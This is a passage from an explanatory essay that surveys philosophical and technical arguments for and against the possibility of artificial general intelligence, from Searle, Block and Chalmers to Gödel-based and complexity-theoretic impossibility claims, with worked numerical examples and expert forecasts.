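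Probability theory supports him up to a point. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be intelligent or not, and an intelligent one would pass a certain exam 90 per cent of the time. If an unintelligent person working unaided would pass only 1 per cent of the time, a pass raises the probability of intelligence to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.01), or 99 per cent. If an unintelligent machine could pass half the time by storing answers to similar questions, a pass raises it only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64 per cent. So the same behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence in a person and weak evidence in a machine, without any bias against machines.

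A better exam would solve the problem in this example. If the questions were so unfamiliar that stored answers would produce a pass only 2 per cent of the time, a machine that passed would have a 98 per cent chance of being intelligent. But when another commenter asked Maudlin whether excellent performance alone could ever persuade him, he said no.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus object to the quality of the evidence as well as the inference. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that claims of AGI confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. In a summary reported in the blog post *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Capraro adds that general intelligence originally meant robustness, generalisation and reliability, and that the same output can come from completely different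 processes. The complaint about benchmarks is a good reason to test models on unfamiliar and messy work. His point about processes is true, but it undermines a claim about ability only if the difference in process eventually leads to a difference in performance.

*Turing cycles*, another blog post, objects that Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as synonyms, although many people use "AGI" almost interchangeably with "superintelligence" and associate it with science-fiction robots. The post also describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in the article's title is yes in one sense and no in another. But Chen and colleagues explicitly distinguish AGI from superintelligence, and they use their terms in close to their literal sense. A reader who has OpenAI's charter in mind could still conclude that machines can already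 do most paid work, which the article doesn't show.

### The Chinese room

John Searle published the most famous argument against inferring understanding from behaviour in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He chooses which characters to pass back by following the rules, which identify characters only by their shapes. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word of the conversation.

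A computer running the same program would do what Searle does, so he concluded that running a program can't by itself produce understanding. He later argued from three premises: programs are purely formal, meaning that they work on the shapes of symbols; minds have contents, since thoughts are about things; and formal rules alone aren't sufficient for contents. He concluded that a program alone isn't sufficient for a mind. Searle regarded the brain as a machine that thinks, so he did not deny that machines could think, but he rejected the idea that the right program is enough, whatever is running it.

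The main reply is that Searle is only one part of a system. The whole system, including the rulebook, the characters and his notes, may understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a brain can understand Chinese though no single nerve cell does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and would still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his brain would then be running a second system, which understands Chinese even though he doesn't.

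It is hard to settle this question by imagining Searle in the Chinese room, because the scene leaves out the scale of the computation. A network with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token. Working without sleep at one operation a second, Searle would need over 6,000 years per token. Most people's intuitions about a man shuffling cards are not much guide to a process that large. But the scale doesn't prove that the system understands anything, and Searle would say that adding more symbol shuffling doesn't produce understanding.

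Searle's Chinese room argument is about understanding, not capability. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so someone who wanted a letter translated could rely on it. If general intelligence is a matter of capability, the argument doesn't show that a computer lacks it. The argument is an objection to Chen and colleagues if they mean that LLMs understand what they write. Ali Hasan complained on Daily Nous that their reply about world models conflicts with Searle's argument without addressing it.

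### Block's lookup-table machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine with even simpler internal processing. A one-hour typed conversation can contain only so many characters, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Programmers go through all of them and store those in which the machine's side is sensible. When an interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the conversation so far and prints the next line. It would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

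The example is meant to show that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what they are. Maudlin uses it against Chen and colleagues' starting definition, because the table could do any task that involves only typing.

The usual reply to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Suppose an interrogator types 5,000 characters in an hour, each carrying about one bit of information, which is close to Claude Shannon's estimate for English. The machine would have to store replies to about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁵, different sequences of messages, far more than any physical machine could hold. Block knew this and thought it didn't matter, because he was making a point about what the word "intelligence" means. One conceivable machine that behaves intelligently without being intelligent is enough to refute a definition based on behaviour.

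But the size does matter for a claim about real machines. Even a five-minute chat in which the interrogator sends four 30-character messages could go in about 2¹²⁰, or 10³⁶, ways. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 × 10¹² bytes at two bytes per weight, so it can't store a separate reply for each possible conversation. It must use general patterns to answer new questions. Maudlin responds that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can be small, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which the argument was supposed to establish.

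A system could still realistically pass a fixed benchmark by storing the answers, since a table of 500 answers would fit easily on a phone. Block's example is therefore relevant to capability in one respect, because his machine performs as well as a person for an hour but cannot respond after that. An examiner who saw only the first hour would wrongly expect it to continue. Unpredictable questions, longer tests and tasks written after training make that mistake less likely.

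### What evidence could settle

Evidence could settle whether present LLMs solve unfamiliar problems, how often they fail, whether they recognise their own mistakes and how much of their success comes from memorised answers. It could also show whether their internal processes have anything in common with human reasoning. Chen and colleagues could be wrong about any of these, since their fourth premise is a claim about performance.

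People agree about what Block's machine does and how it works but disagree about whether to call it intelligent, so no experiment could settle the dispute. If intelligence means being able to do the tasks, the machine has it for an hour. Maudlin thinks it means doing them in something like the way people do. In that case the machine isn't intelligent at all, and whether an LLM is intelligent depends partly on how closely its way of doing the tasks resembles ours.

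The same applies to requirements such as a body, independent goals or an understanding of one's own words. Researchers can test whether a system performs worse without one of them. Someone who still insists on it when its absence doesn't affect performance is using a different definition. An employer choosing a translator may not care about that difference, but it could matter a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the system has a mind.

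## Arguments that a general AI is possible

Existing machines do not meet the stricter definitions of AGI, but better ones might. The most direct argument that AGI is possible is that the human brain already does everything these definitions require, and that a computer could do the same.

### The simulation argument

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as closely as anyone likes.
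3. Therefore a computer could do what a brain does.

The second premise is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. It holds that a computer could simulate any physical process. This principle is easy to confuse with the Church-Turing thesis of 1936, which holds that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following a fixed procedure, such as long division. The older thesis leaves open whether a brain or a hurricane follows such a procedure. If no computer could simulate some natural process, Deutsch's principle would be false, but the Church-Turing thesis could still be true.

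Deutsch found that an ordinary Turing machine can't simulate quantum systems to his standard, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. Ordinary computers can approximate quantum systems, but the computing resources needed grow very quickly with the number of particles. A full description of *n* particles with two states each takes 2^*n* numbers, so 300 particles need about 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This would be a serious problem if thinking depended on the brain's exact quantum state, but there is little evidence that it does.

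Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave a version that doesn't need an exact simulation. By emulation he means copying the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. His argument runs:

1. The human brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws.
2. People will be able to emulate it before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
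4. Therefore there will be such AI before long, unless a disaster, unwillingness or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

"Before long" means within centuries. This conclusion is stronger than the claim that AGI is possible, because it predicts that people will learn how to build it. Someone who wants only the weaker claim can replace the second premise with "emulation is possible in principle".

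The physicist Roger Penrose believes that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a machine that uses those processes too. The machine would still be artificial, though not an ordinary computer. Chalmers answers Searle and Block by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, which is reasonable if the question is what a machine can do. The remaining objection is that a non-physical mind affects the brain in ways nobody can copy. Chalmers, who has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, sees little evidence for this view but doesn't regard the matter as settled.

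### Three objections to the simulation argument

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is impossible and that the simulation argument does not refute their view. As strict materialists, they accept that the brain is physical, but they have three objections to the rest of the argument.

Their first objection is that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They are right, and this objection does bear on whether general AI is possible, since a computer might be unable to simulate a brain if the principle is false. But the simulation argument needs much less than the whole principle. It fails only if the brain contains a process that no computer can approximate and general intelligence depends on that process. Nobody has identified such a process. The objection shows that the argument isn't a proof, which is true of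 most arguments about the physical world.

They also object that nobody could obtain the model or the starting state for a quantum simulation of a brain. The simulation would require the forces on roughly 10^26 interacting particles, their initial state, and details of the surroundings. Quantum mechanics also doesn't allow anyone to measure the complete unknown state of a single system.

This is a good objection to copying one particular brain exactly, but an AGI doesn't have to be a copy. Mild fevers and coffee disturb enormous numbers of particles in the brain, yet people stay intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith point out that intoxication impairs thinking, but that only shows that some disturbances matter. A human genome holds about 6 billion bits, and a fertilised egg grows into an intelligent adult without anyone specifying where the particles go. The egg's other contents and the child's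 surroundings also contribute a great deal, but specifying a general intelligence evidently takes much less information than listing 10^26 particles.

The objection about missing models is therefore about whether AGI is achievable in practice. Landgrebe and Smith more or less accept this, since they don't claim that a brain's dynamics are uncomputable "once known", and they say that their thesis is compatible with simulability in principle. If people never find an adequate model by any method, Landgrebe and Smith could still be right that no machine will ever achieve AGI. But that would be a limit on what people can discover, and the laws of nature might still permit such a machine.

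Landgrebe and Smith's last objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one trajectory, or course of events, and wouldn't predict an open environment. They think this matters because human life is non-ergodic, which roughly means that one long record of it needn't show what else could happen. But a person's life is also a single trajectory, and people don't have to predict their whole environment to be intelligent. If the simulation received live sound and pictures, it would respond to new events as the original brain would. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond suitably to such events without preparation, so an accurate simulation would be intelligent by their definition. Their objection therefore doesn't affect whether general AI is possible or practicable.

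### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and probably much faster.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found a gap in this reasoning. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Any beings who wonder how hard it is to evolve will still live on a planet where it appeared. They would observe the same thing if it appeared on nearly every such planet, so our own existence may be very weak evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

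This reply weakens the argument that engineers will succeed soon, but not the argument that general intelligence is possible. Even if evolution produced general intelligence only once, and by luck, that is enough to show that matter can be arranged into a general intelligence.

How much the reply weakens the inference about difficulty depends on an unsettled question in probability. Suppose a million planets have life, and intelligence evolves either on all of them or on only a thousand. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of all observers. Every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved under either hypothesis, so the fact that it evolved on yours favours neither. Under the self-indication assumption, you also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, which multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by a thousand. That would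 restore the evolutionary argument, but Shulman and Bostrom admit that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence.

They therefore looked for evidence that doesn't depend on the self-indication assumption, such as abilities that evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. Intelligent observers will always find such abilities among their own ancestors, however unlikely they were to evolve, but nothing guaranteed that octopuses would have them too. So the step from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals probably isn't extremely hard. The evidence is limited, because an octopus's way of thinking may not scale up to human level, and the shared ancestor's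 nerve cells may themselves have been unlikely to evolve.

Timing provides more evidence. Call a step in evolution hard if it would usually take longer than the whole time a planet is habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce people and has roughly 1.1 billion habitable years left. Among planets like Earth where intelligence appears in time, the share where it appears at least this early is therefore

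(4.5/5.6)^*n*

This probability is about 22 per cent for seven hard steps, close to the 21 per cent that the economist Robin Hanson calculated. It is 1.3 per cent for twenty steps and less than one in a billion for a hundred. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one came in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But even a single hard step could be almost impossible, so having few of them doesn't mean that intelligence evolves easily.

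Engineers could also try to repeat evolution inside a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's insects have about 10^24 nerve cells between them, and raise the total to 10^25 to allow for other animals. If simulating a cell takes 1,000 arithmetic operations for each second of its life, and the simulation has to fit a billion years of evolution into one, it needs

10^25 × 10^9 × 10^3 = 10^37

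operations a second. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote managed 10^16. Their full range is 10^31 to 10^44, although the cheapest cell model they mention gives about 10^34, not 10^31. Engineers could save a lot by not evolving immune systems or testing obviously lethal mutations, but nobody knows whether this would reduce the figure by 5 powers of ten or 25. Luckily, the evolutionary argument doesn't require engineers to use evolution's method. The developers of LLMs adjust weights directly and train on text by people who had already evolved.

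### AIXI, a perfect agent that no computer can run

Around 2000 Marcus Hutter, who later devised the universal intelligence measure with Legg, defined an agent called AIXI. It treats its surroundings as the output of an unknown program and, at every step, picks the plan *π* that maximises

Σ 2^(−*ℓ*(*q*)) · *V*(*π*, *q*)

The sum runs over every program *q* that would have produced exactly what AIXI has observed so far. *ℓ*(*q*) is the program's length in bits, and *V*(*π*, *q*) is the future reward the plan would earn if *q* were the true program.

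Suppose only two programs fit what AIXI has seen. One is 3 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever. The other is 5 bits long and gives the same reward for pulling the right lever. AIXI values the left lever at 1/8 and the right at 1/32, so it pulls the left. If no reward comes, the 3-bit program no longer fits the evidence, and AIXI switches to the right lever.

Because AIXI considers all possible programs, the same rule lets it learn chess, Finnish or how to run a mine without anyone preparing it. It gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure because AIXI and the measure give possible worlds the same weights. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule AIXI out, since AIXI treats simple worlds as more likely than complicated ones.

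No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to identify every program that fits the evidence. Some programs run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can identify which ones. Hutter described a computable version that considers only programs up to *l* bits long and gives each a time limit *t*, but it needs roughly *t* · 2^*l* time for each decision. If *l* is 1,000 bits, enough for a text message of 125 characters, the factor 2^*l* is about 10^301.

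AIXI shows that a fully general agent can be defined precisely and without contradiction, but it is not evidence that a general agent can work with a realistic amount of computing power. The brain is better evidence for that, since it runs on about 20 watts.

### What universal approximation proves

Some people argue that neural networks in particular could produce general intelligence because they can represent almost any function. George Cybenko proved a version of this second claim in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error above zero, some network with a single layer of hidden units matches the function to within that margin across the whole range. The units can use any fixed function that is continuous and not a polynomial.

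For example, ten units that turn negative totals into zero can approximate *x*² between 0 and 1. Each unit switches on at a different point (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on), so their combined output is ten short straight lines that follow the curve. The error is never more than 0.0025, and more units would make it smaller.

The same network is very inaccurate outside its range. Its last line segment continues straight, so at *x* = 10 it gives 18.1 instead of 100. Landgrebe and Smith make this point about the theorem in general, since real environments don't stay within a fixed range.

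They also point out that the theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, not that training on a finite set of examples will find them. Size can also be a problem. A method that divides each input into ten parts needs ten pieces for one input but 10^100 for a hundred inputs. Networks that work in practice must exploit some pattern in their task, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that there is one.

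They also object that the theorem assumes a stable function to imitate, whereas people change as they learn. This objection is easier to answer, because a function can take a person's whole history as its input, though such a function would be much harder to learn.

The ability to approximate functions is weak evidence that a system could be intelligent, because polynomials have it too. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that they can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval. The universal approximation theorem does remove one reason for thinking that neural networks can't be intelligent, which is that they might be unable to express the right function. But the evidence that training can find useful functions comes from the performance of trained networks.

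### How much computing a brain does

The case that general AI is possible would be weaker if matching a human brain took more computing power than anyone could build. Carlsmith reviewed published estimates and consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He measured computing power in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations on decimal numbers a machine performs each second.

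Most estimates count the signals that pass between nerve cells. The physicist Max Tegmark, for example, multiplied

10^11 nerve cells × 10^4 connections each × 1 signal a second = 10^15

and allowed one operation per signal. Each of these numbers is uncertain. If cells fire ten times a second and each signal needs 100 operations, the answer rises to 10^18. Other methods give a wide range of figures:

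| Approach | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Scaling up from what the retina does (Moravec) | 10^14 |
| Counting signals between cells (Tegmark) | 10^15 |
| Emulating the brain at the level favoured in an informal poll of workshop participants | 10^18 to 10^25 |
| Simulating the random behaviour of single molecules (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^43 |

Carlsmith thinks 10^15 floating-point operations a second are more likely than not to be enough to perform the brain's tasks, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that they need more than 10^21. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information provides a rough check on the upper figure. At body temperature it is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a 20-watt brain can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

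These estimates are of an amount that would be enough, which may be more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. A builder could learn from the count how many bricks would be enough for a new bridge, but not whether a better design could use fewer.

By 2020 a single $10,000 chip could do about 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten of them would reach his central estimate. Hardware limits therefore seem unlikely to make AGI impossible. But the chips would also need enough memory and the right software, and creating that software may take far more computing than running it. Training one image-recognition network took about 10^19 operations, a billion times as many as it used to classify a picture.

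### Emulating the brains of small animals

Emulation is much further behind than hardware. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 nerve cells, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986 after more than a dozen years of work. In 2020 Carlsmith reported that nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to build such a simulation, told him that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does.

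A wiring map shows which cells connect, but not how strongly each affects the next or how those effects change with experience. Cells also send chemical signals that bypass the wiring. Later models have still reproduced parts of an animal's behaviour. In 2024 a team in China connected a model of 136 of the worm's nerve cells to a simulated body, which zigzagged towards food as real worms do. The same year, scientists published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 nerve cells. Philip Shiu and colleagues used this map to build a model of the whole brain, which correctly predicted many of the cells involved in feeding and grooming. But their model gives every cell the same basic electrical properties, and it doesn't learn.

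The slow progress is evidence against Chalmers's premise that people will be able to emulate a human brain before long, though by "before long" he means "within centuries", which leaves plenty of time. It is much weaker evidence that emulation is impossible, because the known obstacles are mostly measurements that researchers have not made.

People might not need to understand a brain to emulate it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor. They could observe every part of it, but the methods failed to explain how it processes information. The simulation still ran video games because it accurately copied the microprocessor's parts and their connections.

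### What experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. Its panel includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of prediction. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025.
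- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates are easy to misread, because they leave out the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying the experts' figures by 0.8 puts it back in:

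| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance therefore passes one half in the late 2050s, not in 2050. This date is approximate because the medians may come from different people.

An expert could be certain that AGI is possible and still answer 80 per cent, so the missing 20 per cent isn't a measure of doubt about whether it is possible. A system that was brilliant at every occupation but one would fail the institute's definition, and so would a system that cost six times as much as a person. War or regulation could stop the work, and the panel might disagree about whether a system qualifies.

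Forecasts like these have tended to be too cautious about near-term progress. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both groups underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks. In the 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. The best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks at that rate when the survey opened, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. But the panel may be better or worse at predicting AGI than at predicting scores on software tasks, since the definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation.

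## Arguments that a general AI is impossible

Some critics think they can show that nobody can ever build an AGI, which would make forecasts about it mean little. Their arguments draw on Gödel's theorems, computational complexity theory, the mathematics of complex systems, or the body's role in human skill.

### Gödel's theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, stated precisely enough for a computer to check every step of a proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic cannot prove every true sentence of arithmetic.

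Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a number, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. For any such system *F*, he could construct a sentence *G* that amounts to "*F* does not prove *G*". If *F* proved *G*, it would also prove that *G* is provable, which contradicts *G*. So a consistent *F* never proves *G*, which means *G* is true.

The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and Roger Penrose, in books of 1989 and 1994, used this result against the idea that the mind is a computer. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) still counts it among the serious challenges to that idea. The argument runs:

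1. A computer that proves theorems is carrying out a formal system, so if it is consistent, it can't prove its own Gödel sentence.
2. A human mathematician can see that this sentence is true.
3. Therefore no computer is the equal of a human mathematician.

The argument's weak point is its claim that the mathematician can see that *G* is true. She can prove that *if* *F* is consistent, *G* is true, but *F* can prove that too. To conclude that *G* is true, she must also know that *F* is consistent. She may have good reason to believe this about a small system that mathematicians have studied for a century. But a program that could do everything she can might have hundreds of billions of weights, and she couldn't tell by inspecting them whether it would ever contradict itself.

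Nobody knows that human mathematicians are consistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, trusted his axioms for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902. If a mathematician's reasoning contains a hidden contradiction, a computer could match her exactly without conflicting with Gödel's theorem, which covers only consistent systems. Lucas replied that people withdraw a claim when they find a contradiction, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves everything, including 2 + 2 = 5. But engineers can also write programs that withdraw claims, unlike formal systems, in which a proved theorem stays proved.

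Turing had considered this objection in 1950 and pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley later suggested such a limit with a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. A program with stronger axioms can also prove a weaker program's Gödel sentence, so recognising a truth that a particular machine cannot prove does not show that the mind is something other than a machine.

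Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, a computer could still be an AGI under the definitions researchers use if it could learn any trade but missed a few arithmetical truths that an ideal mathematician would recognise. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey dozens of theorems about what AI can't do. They treat Gödel's as a limit on reaching perfect certainty and conclude that results of this kind rule out complete guarantees of security. They assume throughout that intelligent behaviour is computable.

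### The Ingenia theorem

Some problems can be solved in principle but would take too long to solve in practice. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size *n*, such as *n*³. For an input of size 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps finishes in a million steps, whereas one that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10^30.

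van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that creating human-like or human-level AI by machine learning is intractable. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so some program must behave as people do. Their claim is that nobody can find such a program in a realistic amount of time:

1. Building AGI by machine learning means solving a problem they call AI-by-Learning.
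2. An efficient method for AI-by-Learning would also give an efficient method for another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. Perfect-vs-Chance has no efficient method.
4. Therefore nobody can build AGI by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

To define AI-by-Learning, they imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who can draw error-free samples of situations paired with what people did in them. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each situation *s* is a string of *n* bits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those a person might display in situation *s*. Dr Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit *K*, for which

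Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The program must choose a human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. The margin *ε*(*n*) can be as small as 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed power *d*, and Dr Ingenia's chance of finding such a program can be just as small.

Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours and 16 of them are human-like in each situation. A random guess is then human-like 1.56 per cent of the time. If *n* is 100 and *d* is 2, the program needs a success rate of only 1.57 per cent, and the training is allowed to fail 9,999 times in 10,000.

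Perfect-vs-Chance is a more artificial problem. Given strings of *n* bits, each labelled 0 or 1, the task is to say which of two things is true, with a guarantee that one of them is. Either some efficient program of at most a given size always gets the label right, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. "Noticeably" here might mean being right 50.1 per cent of the time for strings of 100 bits. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable if, as is widely believed but unproven, some problems with easily checked answers have no efficient method of solution.

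Van Rooij and colleagues connect the two problems by supposing that an efficient learning method for AI-by-Learning exists. They run it many times on samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, then test each resulting program on new samples and keep the best one. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists; otherwise, none exists. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such learning method can exist.

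van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that resembles a human mind only until somebody tests it rigorously. They extend this to substantial parts of the mind, such as language and reasoning. They also reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece, because an efficient way to make and join the pieces would be an efficient way to make the whole.

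### Guerzhoy's reply to the theorem

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), points out a gap between the theorem and the claim about AGI. The informal argument concerns samples of human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that works on samples from almost any source. Even if no method can learn from every source, one might still be able to learn from human behaviour. Similarly, a particular code may be breakable even if no quick method breaks every code.

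He tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels of the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection used to train image-recognition programs. Every step still works, so the same reasoning would show that learning to label those pictures is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it well in 2012. The reasoning would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which is very easy.

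The proof's only restriction on the source is that a computer must be able to sample from it efficiently. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and her paper both imply that this restriction is significant. He replies that it still allows sources quite unlike people, including ones that scramble their answers with a cryptographic function designed to be irreversible. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves.

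One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including cryptographic ones, so their behaviour must contain unlearnable parts. But people need pen and paper for long calculations, and if the samples include the written steps, learning becomes much easier. If somebody removes the steps or hides a secret key, the behaviour may be impossible to learn, but that is little evidence about whether a machine can learn to think. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is learnable, and he accepts that engineers may never find an inductive bias suited to it.

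Dr Ingenia's very low target also creates a problem for the claim that present systems "necessarily fail" to reach it. Predicting the next word is a version of AI-by-Learning, with the preceding text as the situation and the words a person might write next as the human-like behaviours. LLMs do this far better than chance. If such text makes up 1 per cent of all situations in the earlier example, and a model is right half the time there and guesses everywhere else, its overall success rate is about 2.05 per cent, well above the required 1.57. Success at one level of complexity can't refute the theorem, which concerns how the difficulty grows as situations get more complex, but for the same reason the theorem can't show that a particular system must fail.

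Children's learning also casts doubt on the broad conclusion. If thinking is computation, a child's brain is a learning method, and children learn to behave like the people around them within a few years, presumably because they inherit brains suited to the task. The theorem leaves open whether engineers can find an equally suitable starting point.

Van Rooij and colleagues also treat human-like and human-level AI together, although a machine could be general without acting as people do. Dr Ingenia's program gets credit only for behaviour a person might display, so it might get none for a proof no person would have thought of. Developers train models to copy people, but they also reward them for correct answers and working programs. So even a sound proof that imitation is intractable would leave open other ways to build a general machine.

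### Complex systems and non-ergodic processes

Landgrebe and Smith, whose objections to simulating a brain concern whether anyone could obtain an adequate model of it, have a related argument against learning from data:

1. Human beings and their surroundings are complex systems, which keep changing and depend on context.
2. Such systems are non-ergodic, so data from their past can't fix how they will behave later.
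3. A machine with general intelligence would need a model that predicts them.
4. Therefore no machine will have general intelligence.

Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of an idealised bottle of water at rest. Each particle eventually spends equal time in every part of the bottle, so a long record of one particle matches a snapshot of them all.

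They illustrate the opposite with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a coin toss multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor across many players is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5 per cent a round. But a single player who keeps going will win about half the rounds, so the typical factor per round is √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5 per cent.

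If four players start with £100 each and get the four possible results of two tosses, they finish with £225, £90, £90 and £36. Their average is £110.25, although three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected amount is about £13,150 because a few players win enormous sums, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52p.

Training a machine learning model reduces its average loss on past examples. A low average loss is a good sign for future cases only if they come from the same distribution as those examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life always produces situations from outside that distribution, so a model can do very well in training and testing and still fail later.

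There is no guarantee that a model will handle new kinds of cases, but that doesn't mean it will fail. Suppose it errs on 2 per cent of familiar cases, and 10 per cent of future cases are of a new kind. Its overall error rate could be anywhere from 1.8 per cent, if it handles all the new cases, to 11.8 per cent, if it handles none. The actual rate depends on how well the model generalises, which researchers have to measure.

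The gamble also shows that a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to learn. Anyone who watched a few hundred rounds could work out the two multipliers and their odds, then calculate both averages. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is simpler than real complex systems, which they say lack its regularity. Their argument therefore depends on human life having little regularity, but it seems to have a lot. For example, grammar changes slowly, and dropped cups fall. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that LLMs are computable partial models of a complex system, for instance of mostly correct syntax.

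### Whether intelligence requires prediction

The most doubtful claim in Landgrebe and Smith's argument is that a general machine must be able to predict complex systems. In their earlier book, they wrote that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine that replaces people at complex tasks. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, asks whether people make exact predictions when they do these tasks. They don't need to. For example, a teacher can't predict what a class of nine-year-olds will ask, but she can usually answer their questions.

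Landgrebe and Smith also want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers aren't perfect either, so the two should be compared by their total number of serious accidents. Acting well often requires much less prediction than Landgrebe and Smith suppose. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm by measuring the temperature and responding to it, without forecasting the weather.

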